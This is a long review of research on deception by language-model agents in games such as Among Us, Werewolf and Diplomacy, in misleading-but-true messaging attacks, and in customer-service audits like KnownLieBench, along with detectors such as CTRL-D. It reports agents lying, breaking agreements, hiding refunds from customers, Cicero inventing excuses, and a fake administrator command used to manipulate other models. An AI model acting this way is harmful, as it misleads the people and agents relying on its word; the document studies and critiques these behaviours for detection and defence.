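*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with more ways to lie. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, build industry or weapons and can attack their neighbours on a network. They share a natural resource, and all of them lose if it runs out. The researchers falsely tell the agents that green industry can restore this resource, and call this deception gaslighting. To study the agents' own lies, the researchers have each agent declare whom it will attack in the next turn, if anyone, and compare the declaration with what the agent does.

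| Declaration | Next action | Category |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | no attack | honest peace |
| Attack agent 1 | attacks agent 1 | honest threat |
| Attack agent 1 | no attack | bluff |
| Attack agent 1 | attacks agent 2 | diversion |
| No attack | attacks someone | backstab |

The last three categories count as lies. Across about 18,700 declarations, agents lied 44% of the time when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when it permitted lying. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs made up 0.4% to 2%.

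These rates probably overstate deliberate deception. There is no private plan to compare with the declaration, so an agent that sincerely threatens a neighbour and then finds a better target counts as lying. The backstabbing figure is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all declarations. If agents rarely promised peace, the figure would be low even if they broke a large share of those promises.

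In a further test, the researchers told agents how much of the shared resource was left. The lie rate stayed between 65% and 70%, but agents made fewer diversions and more bluffs. When the resource was plentiful at the start, the share left at the end fell from 73% without this information to 57% with it, perhaps because agents used more when told that plenty remained. When it was scarce, every run ended in extinction with or without the information, although attacks fell from 284 to 223. Each condition had only five runs.

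### Scripted liars and hidden messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies how agents respond to a liar by including a player scripted to lie. In each round, four players each broadcast one word and then choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Everyone earns 10 if all four hunt the stag. Otherwise, stag hunters get 0 and hare hunters get 3. The scripted player, called the Byzantine player, always broadcasts "stag" and hunts the hare.

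In the Byzantine generals problem, four participants can cope with one liar because only the honest ones have to agree. In this stag hunt, catching the stag also required the liar's cooperation, so no way of exchanging messages could have made the hunt succeed. The other players could at best notice the lie and switch to the hare.

Many of the other players were slow to switch to the hare. In the first round, they chose the stag 98% of the time. This fell to 43% in the second round, after they had seen the betrayal, and was still 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched for good after the first betrayal. Qwen and Llama kept returning to the stag, and earned an average of 0.45 per round compared with 2.42 for the other two. In one recorded case, Qwen noted that the same player had repeatedly hunted the hare, but took the player's continued friendly messages as a sign of growing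 trust.

When the script lied less consistently, hunting the stag half the time, the three other players could have averaged 5 each by always hunting the stag, or 3 by always hunting the hare. But all four players hunted the stag in only 12% of rounds, and the three averaged 2.37, less than they would have earned by always hunting either animal.

El Mir and colleagues also ran the game without a scripted liar and varied which messages the agents could see. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which all four hunted the stag.

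| Messages visible to each agent | Agents told about the arrangement | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player's, except at the centre (star) | 0% | 80% |

Missing messages did little harm if agents did not know about them. El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents stop cooperating because they worry about what the unseen players intend. This is plausible, but the prompts differed in other ways. Agents that were told about the arrangement also had to consider what unseen players might have said, and their prompt included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" Agents that were not told did not know how many players there were. Even when everyone could see every message, cooperation was 30 percentage points lower with the prompt that described the arrangement, so the wording probably accounts for some of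 the effect.

With a scripted liar in the star network, the other players chose the stag 13% of the time if the liar was at the centre and 28% if an honest player was. With a liar present and every message visible to everyone, they chose it 50% of the time. Choosing the stag never succeeded in these runs, so the players lost less to the liar in the star network.

### When cheap talk helps

Cheap talk can also make agents much better off. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents buy materials for private projects from a shared supply. Each agent could send up to five messages before ordering. If their combined orders for any material exceeded the supply, neither agent earned anything. The researchers measured efficiency as the pair's joint reward divided by the maximum possible joint reward.

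| Conflict between the agents' goals | Efficiency without messages | Efficiency with messages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

The agents wanted different shares of the materials, but neither wanted to exceed the supply. This common interest made messages useful. In the high-conflict games, the agents exceeded the supply in about 78% of rounds without messages and 30% with them. The Diner's Dilemma has no such shared danger, since each agent can safely order the expensive dish whatever the others do.

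Agents also broke agreements in this experiment, often without any clear intent to deceive, though a broken agreement can harm the partner as much either way. A model used to label the transcripts marked abandoned agreements in 17.1% of all rounds and 41.7% of rounds in which orders exceeded the supply. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out their orders without referring to it. Others proposed a plan, got their partner's agreement, and then switched when they found a more profitable order. Showing one pair of models each other's projects barely changed the rate of abandoned agreements (14.8% before, 13.8% after), so missing information was not the main cause.

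*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a different benefit, steadier play, in four small open-weight models. Pairs of agents played four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. Messages reduced the rate at which agents switched actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. They also raised mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points and payoffs by 0.40 to 1.04 per agent per round, depending on the game.

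Much of this improvement came from agents switching actions less often. Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents alternated between their two actions in every round, even in games where one action was always better. Messages reduced switching by 83.2 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for Granite, but only by 14.5 for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. Five of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting became less stable with messages. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, also found that messages usually made play more stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although the effect again depended on the model.

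A channel that agents often use to lie can still help the group. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, letting agents declare their attacks reduced the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%. The declarations helped preserve the shared resource, but the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%, and the number of attacks rose slightly.

### From games to deployed agents

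Shi and colleagues state that their rates are not estimates of deception in deployed systems. Their prompts give agents the exact payoffs and tell them to maximise their own outcome, and an agent that breaks its word risks only a lower trust rating. A company's purchasing agent would have to work out what it might gain by lying, and instructions, contracts or penalties might discourage it from doing so.

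The games show that models can break their announcements without being told to lie. Researchers can also use them to find out what changes an agent's behaviour, by replacing one model or one sentence of the prompt and running the game again. A market operator could use the three-stage procedure with its own payoffs, message format and mix of models, but would need to add two conditions that Shi and colleagues did not include. The first would have no announcements, to test whether they affect the outcome at all. In the second, the operator would change some announcements before they arrived, to test whether the receivers acted on them.

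The procedure would still detect only some kinds of deception, because it checks only one part of the message, the announced move, against a single action. Agents in Shi and colleagues' games also gave public reasons for their moves, but the researchers did not score those reasons. An agent that planned, announced and made the same move would count as fully honest even if it gave the others a misleading reason for it.

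## Hidden-role games and Diplomacy: checking words against moves

Some games let players do more than announce a move. In *Among Us* and *Diplomacy*, they can accuse one another, make excuses, propose alliances or just chat. Each player still has an assigned role or country and chooses from a fixed set of legal moves or votes. The software records all of this, so researchers can compare much of what players say with what they do.

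### Impostors in Among Us

Most players in *Among Us* are crewmates, who do tasks around a map. A few are impostors, who pretend to be crewmates and kill them. When a player finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject someone. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many impostors as crewmates.

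Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, 100 in each of 11 set-ups, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. They gave the impostors a goal but did not tell them to lie. A second language model, Gemini, classified the 34,882 usable utterances using speech act theory, which also underlies KQML's message types. About 98% were directives, which try to get others to do something ("Let's all check Electrical next"). Factual claims, such as denials and alibis, made up 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates'.

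The 98% figure is less reliable than it looks. Gemini labelled the whole set three times, and only 40.9% of utterances got the same label each time. If every run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, at least 94% would have got the same label each time. At least one run must therefore have put about a fifth or more of the utterances in other categories.

Gemini labelled deception more consistently, with 87.2% of labels identical across three runs. Equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", made up 91.2% of the utterances classed as deceptive. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and the rest were unusable. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training penalises models for stating falsehoods but not for being vague. This is plausible, but they tested only one model and did not compare it with a version that lacked such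 training.

There is also some doubt about what the 91.2% measures. The published categories include no label for an honest statement, and Milkowski and Weninger report the same categories for crewmates, who had no role to hide. "Equivocation" may partly reflect how vaguely Llama talks in any role. Gemini also assigned the labels by reading the dialogue without comparing it with the game log, which is needed to tell whether an impostor lied about, for example, having been in Medbay.

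Games with more ejections contained more equivocation (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But an ejection requires a meeting, and each meeting adds talk, so equivocation would increase with ejections even if no agent reacted to suspicion. Equivocating also did not help impostors win, since the amount of each kind of deception barely predicted the result. Crews won more often when their meetings led to ejections, while the amount of talk made little difference.

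### Whose word counts as a lie

Other studies of hidden-role games label lies differently. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which studies the game Mafia, counts everything a mafia player says as a lie. This works as a test of how well a player hides its role, but a mafia player who correctly reports someone's vote would count as lying.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had agents in the similar game Werewolf mark which of their own statements were deceptive. In the results by role, werewolves marked 76% of their statements as deceptive, but villagers, who had no role to hide, marked 71% of theirs. The abstract gives very different figures for the same 100 games (7,320 statements instead of 324, and a rate of 31% for werewolves), so none of these rates is reliable.

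The game record can settle some of these cases. *Age of LLM* (2026) examined 1,804 free messages from a two-player strategy game and found that losing models claimed strength they did not have on the board. Winning models boasted at a similar rate, in 27% of the messages checked. An opponent that knew both rates would learn almost nothing from a boast, so the boasts, though often false, need not have misled anyone.

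*Lies We Can See* (2026) moves *Among Us* into a three-dimensional world, where agents can deceive by their movements as well as their words. It also cites work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who detected deception from a model's internal activations. A buyer could not use that method because it cannot see the activations of a supplier's agent.

### Formal contracts in Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game for seven players, each with armies and fleets on a map of Europe. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, players negotiate in private, write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously.

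*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) illustrates why units need support. If a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, neither succeeds. With support from another unit in Picardy, the red unit gets in. Players can support each other's units, so a promise of support is valuable, but the rules do not enforce such promises.

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, replaced conversation with formal contracts that limit what two players may do on the next turn. They tested two protocols:

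- Mutual Proposal: the only possible contract is peace. Neither player may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it.
- Propose-Choose: each player can offer every other player a contract that fixes both players' exact orders. Each player then picks one of the contracts it has made or received, and a contract takes effect only if both parties pick it.

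The agents simulate the next turn to estimate how a contract would change each side's chance of winning. In Propose-Choose, they look for the contract with the largest product of the two gains, the same rule the postmen used to divide their letters. When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not negotiate. With peace contracts, the figure was 1.56.

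### Breaking contracts and punishing the breaker

Kramár and colleagues then allowed some agents to break their contracts. A "conditional deviator" signs a contract, then works out its best move assuming its partner will comply. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

One defence is to refuse all further contracts with an agent that has broken one. This reduced the deviators' advantage, but punishing them worked better. An ordinary agent chooses the move that gives it the best chance of winning, V<sub>i</sub>. After agent j breaks a contract, a "sanctioning" agent instead maximises

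V<sub>i</sub> − V<sub>j</sub>

for the rest of the game. Suppose one move gives the sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 10%. The sanctioning agent picks the second, because 0.17 − 0.10 is greater than 0.20 − 0.25. It gives up 3 percentage points to cost the deviator 15. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents.

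A deviator can adapt by choosing when to break a contract. Kramár and colleagues' "learned deviator" keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned both thresholds in games against six sanctioning agents.

| Best learned deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
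| Win rate relative to a sanctioning agent | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions made nearly all the communication truthful and left the deviator with only a small advantage. But an agent that keeps 99.8% of its contracts may still betray a partner as soon as it would gain from doing so, like the eBay sellers who built up good ratings before offering the fake painting. A more flexible deviator might also gain more, since this one could adjust only two thresholds.

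Punishing others puts an agent at a disadvantage. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. The researchers suggest that reputation systems or repeated games against the same opponents could keep them cooperating.

### Lies that players labelled themselves

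People playing *Diplomacy* negotiate in ordinary language, so deciding what counts as a lie is harder than checking a contract. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues collected 12 games in which the sender of each message marked whether it was a lie and the receiver marked whether it seemed true. Senders labelled 842 of the 17,289 messages, or 4.9%, as lies.

Later games that used the same labels show how poor people are at spotting lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games between people and copies of Cicero, Meta's program that negotiates in English. Senders labelled 45 of the 2,276 messages between people as lies. Receivers suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were among the 45 labelled lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

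Classifiers that rely on the text also detect lies poorly. On a test set of 1,000 messages from the 2020 games, a neural network designed by Peskov and colleagues had a precision of 0.26 (26% of the messages it flagged were lies) and a recall of 0.17 (it flagged 17% of the lies). *PU-Lie* (2025), a later classifier for the same data, treats unlabelled messages as a mixture of lies and truths instead of assuming they are honest.

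### Translating messages into moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues' 2024 study also looked for broken promises by comparing messages with orders. The method has three steps:

1. A parser translates each message into Abstract Meaning Representation, a structured format that identifies the action, the units and the places.
2. The program extracts any move the sender has promised, including one it has agreed to at another player's request.
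3. If the promised move is missing from the sender's final orders, the program records a broken commitment.

For example, if England offers to support a German move into Sweden and Germany agrees, Germany has committed to that move. If the German unit attacks Norway instead, Germany has broken that commitment.

Translating players' messages into moves is difficult because players leave out what the board makes obvious. Of the 8,878 utterances people annotated to train a parser, half contained no move and only 598 included all the necessary details. Programs have been able to avoid this problem since 2002 by using DAIDE, a structured language for proposing alliances and moves in *Diplomacy*.

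On a sample of about 4,800 messages, the method had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. It found broken commitments in 1.5% of people's messages to one another, 1.2% of their messages to Cicero, and 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people. People nevertheless suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of one another's. Since about half the detections were false alarms, the apparent difference in broken commitments between people and Cicero could disappear if the parser made more mistakes with people's looser English.

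Cicero can have a low rate of broken commitments and still be dishonest. *AI Deception* (2023) found cases in Cicero's game transcripts where it betrayed allies and broke deals. In one game, Cicero explained an absence with a made-up story about a girlfriend. The parser could not detect this lie because the message promised no move.

The researchers also recorded each player's intended orders before negotiation so they could test whether messages changed what receivers did, as Lowe and colleagues recommend. People switched to a suggested move 21.1% of the time when another person suggested it and 10.9% of the time when Cicero did.

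### Would following the advice hurt?

A broken promise shows up only when players reveal their orders, after the receiver has acted. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a method meant to warn the receiver before then. CTRL-D uses the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to support an attack and promises help in return. The invented numbers below are estimates of each player's future reward.

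| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria betrays Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Italy follows the advice | Italy 0.30 | Italy 0.05, Austria 0.35 |
| Italy keeps to its own plan | Italy 0.20 | Austria 0.20 |

CTRL-D calculates three differences:

- Bait is what Italy gains by accepting if Austria is honest: 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.
- Switch is what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria betrays it: 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.
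- Edge is what a treacherous Austria gains if Italy accepts: 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

A small neural network uses these values and a numerical representation of the message's wording to classify whether the message should be flagged. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, 80 of which were lies.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
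| Llama 3.1, comparing proposed orders with Cicero's predictions | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Peskov and colleagues' network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with moves translated by people | 0.960 | 0.300 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. Llama caught more than twice as many lies when asked directly, but it also flagged 412 honest messages, so players would soon ignore its warnings. CTRL-D's precision of 0.95 is uncertain because it is based on so few messages, and one more false alarm would have lowered it to 0.90.

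CTRL-D's one false alarm was a message from Germany, which could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its promise. CTRL-D flags offers that would be profitable to betray, including some that players honor.

CTRL-D missed 61 lies. It found no proposed move to evaluate in 41 of them, and none of those 41 was a lie about moves. When people corrected the translations of the other 20, CTRL-D caught 24 lies instead of 19. Requiring players to make proposals in a structured format would therefore have helped only a little, because most of the missed lies were not about moves. *PU-Lie* quotes a message labelled a lie in which Italy assures another player that everything it has said all game has been true.

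The researchers then applied CTRL-D to a much larger set of games involving people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of those deceptive. The comparison method, based on Cicero's predictions, had a precision of 28.2%. The researchers could not measure recall because these games had no lie labels. The reviewers also compared promises with orders, so they could confirm only lies about moves.

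Language models can influence other players without proposing a move. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, set up a position in which every other player considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations by more than twice as much. All the players receiving the messages ran on Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, so stronger models might be harder to fool. Checking who sent the fake command would expose it, but comparing messages with orders would not.

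### Without a game log

In *Diplomacy*, the game engine records orders accurately and every player sees them, so sanctioning agents always know who broke a contract. In a market, a delivery can be late because the supplier made an insincere promise or because a lorry broke down, and the buyer may not be able to tell which. Buyers that punished every late delivery would therefore sometimes punish honest suppliers. Kramár and colleagues' results do not show whether sanctions would still benefit the agents that impose them if those agents made such mistakes.

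A buyer would also find CTRL-D's calculation hard to copy. It relies on Cicero's estimates, which come from training on a game with known rules and a shared board. To work out a supplier's edge, the buyer would need to know the supplier's costs, stock and other customers, which the supplier has good reason to keep private.

The 4.9% lie rate, like Shi and colleagues' rates, is not an estimate for real markets, because *Diplomacy* players expect deception. A market operator also could not measure its own suppliers' lie rate this way. Peskov and colleagues' players could label their lies without losing anything in the game, but a supplier's agent that admitted to lying would give buyers a reason to go elsewhere.

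Some statements cannot be checked even against a complete record of moves. *Diplomacy* players often ask whether someone has been talking to a rival, and the moves on the board do not reveal a false answer. Likewise, a record of orders and deliveries cannot confirm a supplier's claim about quality.

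## Experiments with true statements arranged to mislead

A supplier may still mislead a buyer that can verify everything it says, by selecting and arranging true statements. Researchers have tested how well this works on language models that read social media posts and on people playing for small sums of money.

### True parts and a false conclusion

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of deception by two conditions. Let G be the true state of affairs, E the set of statements the receiver sees, H<sub>f</sub> a false hypothesis and H<sub>r</sub> the true one.

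- Local truth: every statement e in E is consistent with the facts, so P(e | G) = 1.
- Global lie: the statements together leave the receiver thinking the false hypothesis is more likely than the true one, so P(H<sub>f</sub> | E) > P(H<sub>r</sub> | E).

Suppose a supplier's agent reports that it switched to padded boxes in May and that breakages halved in June. Both reports are true. But breakages fell only because the supplier stopped selling glassware in May, which it doesn't mention. The buyer starts out 30% sure that padded boxes prevent breakages. It thinks a fall this large has an 80% chance of happening if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. After reading the two reports, its probability that the boxes work is

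(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

so both conditions hold, and the buyer may pay extra for useless padding. If the supplier had mentioned the glassware, the buyer would have expected a fall either way. With chances of 90% and 80% instead, its probability would have been only 0.33.

The two reports also mislead by Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test, since they lower the probability that the receiver assigns to the truth from 0.7 to 0.37. The global-lie condition is cruder because it ignores what the receiver believed beforehand. If the boxes did not work, a message that lowered a buyer's confidence that they did from 90% to 60% would meet the condition, even though it brought the buyer closer to the truth.

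### Language models that read true posts

To test the attack, Hu and colleagues built a data set called CoPHEME from Twitter posts about six news events, including a siege in Sydney and the Germanwings plane crash. It has 4,950 posts to use as evidence and 1,090 rumours as targets. A team of language-model agents selected material from the posts, arranged it to favour a rumour, and published it through several accounts. Another model, acting as a neutral analyst, read the feed and drew its own conclusions before the researchers asked it whether it believed the rumour.

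The proprietary models accepted the rumours 74.4% of the time on average, and the open-weight models 70.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. The abstract refers to 14 model families, but the researchers tested 14 models from four families.

Among the open-weight models, those specialised for reasoning were more susceptible.

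| Parameters | Standard Qwen model | Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 76.8% |

Asking two of the models to reason step by step raised their rates by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. These increases are small, and for one of the models the paper gives two starting rates for the same event, 74.9% and 77.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that models trained to build causal chains will also build false ones. However, they found the opposite trend among proprietary models. GPT-4.1 accepted 65.9% of the rumours, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano accepted 85.5%. The results do not show that better reasoning generally makes a model easier to mislead.

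The success rates are also hard to interpret because no analyst read an ordinary selection of posts, which would have shown how many rumours the models accept without the attackers' arrangement. The arrangement clearly mattered, since success on one event fell from 77.0% to 26.8% when a single agent did all the attackers' work. But some targets were unverified rumours, so accepting one was not necessarily a mistake.

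Some of the published examples also fit the definition poorly. One rumour, which the researchers classify as false, says that 13 hostages were in the Sydney café, and the material arranged to support it includes a count of 13 people. An analyst that believes the rumour is repeating what it has read rather than combining innocent facts wrongly. The rates may therefore cover both misleading arrangements and something closer to ordinary false statements.

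Hu and colleagues tried two defences, and both still accepted the rumours more than 60% of the time. The first was a majority vote among five analysts that had read the same feed. Voting helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If five analysts each independently had a 74.4% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would accept it 89% of the time. The second defence was an AI judge that read the posts and the analysts' reports. It did slightly better than the vote, but it ran on the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in the table, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an analyst.

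### People who would rather evade than lie

*Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) compared a true but misleading statement with a direct lie, claimed ignorance and silence. Its three experiments had 3,615 participants. A wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments picked a colour, and a sender messaged a receiver about it, who then guessed the colour. The receiver earned £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. The sender earned £2 if the receiver guessed red and £1 otherwise, whatever the true colour.

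The sender could see the colour on 14 of the segments (6 red and 8 blue), but not on the other 6 (5 red and 1 blue). Senders chose a message only when they saw blue, and each could choose only between the truth and one form of deception. Otherwise the computer sent an honest message, which was identical to one of the deceptive ones. A receiver who read "I don't know the colour of the segment", for example, could not tell whether the sender really didn't know.

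The table shows the percentages that two of the researchers give in a summary for Warwick Business School, and the chance of red that follows from them.

| Deceptive option | Senders who chose it over the truth | Chance of red after this message |
|---|---|---|
| "The segment is RED" | 46% | 62% |
| "I don't know the colour of the segment" | 51% | 50% |
| "The segment was more likely to be RED than BLUE" | 56% | 48% |
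| Silence | 54% | 48% |

The third message is true because it is in the past tense, and red was more likely before the spin. Senders chose this partial truth and silence significantly more often than the direct lie, but the difference between claimed ignorance and the direct lie could be due to chance. On average, senders thought receivers would be at least as likely to guess red after the direct lie as after any evasion, so they did not expect to earn more by evading. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that evading the truth is psychologically easier than stating a falsehood.

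Senders avoid direct lies partly because they fear looking dishonest. In a second experiment, senders knew that the receiver would later find out whether they had seen the colour. The share who chose silence fell from 54% to 45%, but partial truth remained significantly more common than direct lying.

Receivers guessed red most often after the direct statement, less often after the partial truth, and least often after silence or claimed ignorance. Alempaki and colleagues think that receivers took the messages at face value, partly because they expected the same amount of deception in every group. But receivers who expect equal deception can still have reason to guess differently across groups. If a share q of senders deceive, the chance of red is 6/(6 + 8q) after the direct statement and 5/(6 + 8q) after the partial truth, silence or claimed ignorance. A receiver who thinks that 60% of senders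 deceive should therefore guess red after the direct statement and blue after the others.

The comparison between partial truth and silence is better evidence that receivers were naive. Everyone already knew that most of the wheel was red, so the partial truth told receivers nothing new. Yet they were about 13 percentage points more likely to guess red after it than after silence, adjusting for beliefs and demographics. People also found a misleading truth easier to send than a lie. Language models may have a similar preference if training discourages them from stating falsehoods, which Milkowski and Weninger suggested as an explanation for the equivocation in *Among Us*.

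### Checking every claim in a transcript

An audit that looks only for false statements would miss this kind of evasion. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents a careful audit of that type, KnownLieBench. It places a language-model agent between a customer and a company that would profit by denying what the customer is owed. The test has three stages:

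1. The agent reads the policy and the customer's record, and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score only cases in which it answers correctly.
2. The agent receives a private business objective, such as avoiding cash refunds, and talks to a simulated customer. Nobody tells it to lie.
3. A judge, GPT-5.1, checks every factual claim the agent made against the policy. A lie counts only if the judge can quote the agent's exact words.

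The first stage helps separate lies from errors, but it checks only whether the agent knows what the customer is owed, so it cannot show whether an invented fee is a lie or an error. To cover such cases, the researchers also ran the conversations without the business objective. All 16 models with published results for this control made false claims in at most 2.1% of these conversations.

The average across 18 models was about 24% to 25% with the objective and about 69% with an explicit instruction to deceive. Under the objective alone, GPT-5.5 made no false claims, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52% to 54% of cases.

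Under the judge's instructions, omission, steering and overselling do not count as false claims, and neither does any true statement. Suppose an agent knows that a customer is owed a refund to their card, but offers store credit with a 10% bonus without mentioning the card refund, and the customer accepts. If the bonus is real, KnownLieBench records no deception. GPT-5.5's score of zero therefore means that it stated no falsehoods, but does not show whether its customers learned what they were owed.

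The researchers label omissions only in conversations that contain a lie. Omission accompanied 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls. These figures don't measure how often an agent leaves something out instead of lying. Researchers could measure that from the same records, since the judge notes whether the agent mentioned the remedy and the software records whether the customer got it. They could count the conversations in which the agent said nothing false, never mentioned the remedy and withheld it.

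The narrow rule makes sense because an auditor can check a false claim against a written policy, but must decide what the agent should have said before it can identify an omission. Even under this rule, human reviewers rejected 9.3% of the judge's lie labels in a validation test.

### Testing the conclusion

A detector can catch a misleading arrangement only by examining the conclusion the receiver draws. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with a benchmark for agents that act on a user's behalf. They first work out which option the clean evidence supports, given the user's needs, then add manipulative material and check whether the agent still chooses that option. A separate score measures whether the evidence supports each reason the agent gives. An agent can do well on that score and still choose the wrong option, because reasons that are sound individually may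 not justify the choice.

Similarly, a buyer's agent could compare its conclusions from the supplier's message with those from a fuller record. With the padded boxes, the probabilities would be 0.63 from the message and 0.33 from the fuller record, and the buyer could detect the problem from the gap. But to make this comparison, the buyer would have to know about the glassware, which the supplier left out.

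A buyer without the missing fact can still allow for the supplier's freedom to choose what it reports. Suppose the supplier tried padded boxes at five depots and reported only one where breakages fell. If the boxes are useless, each depot has a 20% chance of a fall, so the chance of at least one success to report is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, assuming the depots are independent. If the boxes work, a success is almost certain. The buyer's probability that they work should then be

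0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.67) = 0.39

instead of 0.63. To make this correction, the buyer needs to know how many depots took part. A market operator could make the number of trials a required field, just as it could ban blank test scores.

Hu and colleagues proposed several other defences but tested none of them. A monitor could look for sudden jumps in an agent's beliefs, although decisive honest evidence would also cause one. It could compare several models and treat unusually close agreement as suspicious, but good evidence also makes models agree. Their most direct proposal is to trace each step of the reasoning and flag any causal link that does not appear in any single source. In the box example, none of the reports includes the claim that the padding caused the fall. Such a detector would also flag many correct inferences, so a flag would be better used to prompt a follow-up question than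 as proof of deception.

Anyone with access to the sender's model could also examine its internal activity. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) report that lies of omission and outright false statements produce distinguishable patterns in a model's activations. They worked mainly with one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This finding also doesn't show that activations can distinguish a deliberate omission from an answer that is merely short.

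### When leaving something out is deception

Researchers disagree about how to classify omissions even when they know exactly what the sender knew and said. Alempaki and colleagues follow Sobel in comparing a message with the others the sender could have sent. By this standard, a sender who sees blue and stays silent deceives the receiver, just as one who says "red" does. KnownLieBench counts only saying "red" as deception. Huang and colleagues treat some silence as a duty, and their benchmark penalises an agent for revealing facts that the other side could exploit. For example, they count GPT-5.5's disclosure of a user's budget during a rent negotiation as a failure.

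Under Sobel's definition, a tenant's agent that withholds the tenant's budget is deceptive whenever disclosing it would make the landlord's beliefs more accurate. Most negotiators would find that too strict. The KnownLieBench rule is too lenient, because it clears an agent that hides a refund from a customer who is entitled to it. One difference is that the landlord has no right to know the tenant's budget. But whether someone has a right to a fact depends on laws, contracts and customs, which an auditor cannot determine from a transcript.

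Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test would separate many ordinary secrets from misleading truths. Keeping quiet about a budget can leave the landlord's beliefs unchanged, whereas the reports about padded boxes made the buyer more confident in something false. But the test can also fail to flag harmful omissions, such as leaving out the ten-week delivery time. According to the unravelling argument, a wary buyer would treat the missing delivery time as bad news, but the receivers in Alempaki and colleagues' experiment were often not wary enough.

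Studies of ordinary people's judgements also give mixed results on whether misleading someone with true statements is as bad as lying. In a pilot survey by Alempaki and colleagues, 201 people rated the direct lie as most deceptive, followed by claimed ignorance, partial truth and silence. But PsyPost reports research by Rogers and colleagues in which people who had been misled by true statements judged the sender as harshly as if the sender had lied. The senders tended to think they had behaved more ethically because their statements were true.

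## False claims in deployed agent protocols

A buyer's agent can now hire an agent it has never dealt with before, because developers have agreed on public protocols for such exchanges. Two prominent ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which covers how an agent uses a tool such as a database, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which covers how one agent hands work to another. Google released A2A in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the protocol's current version to March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed that version in November.

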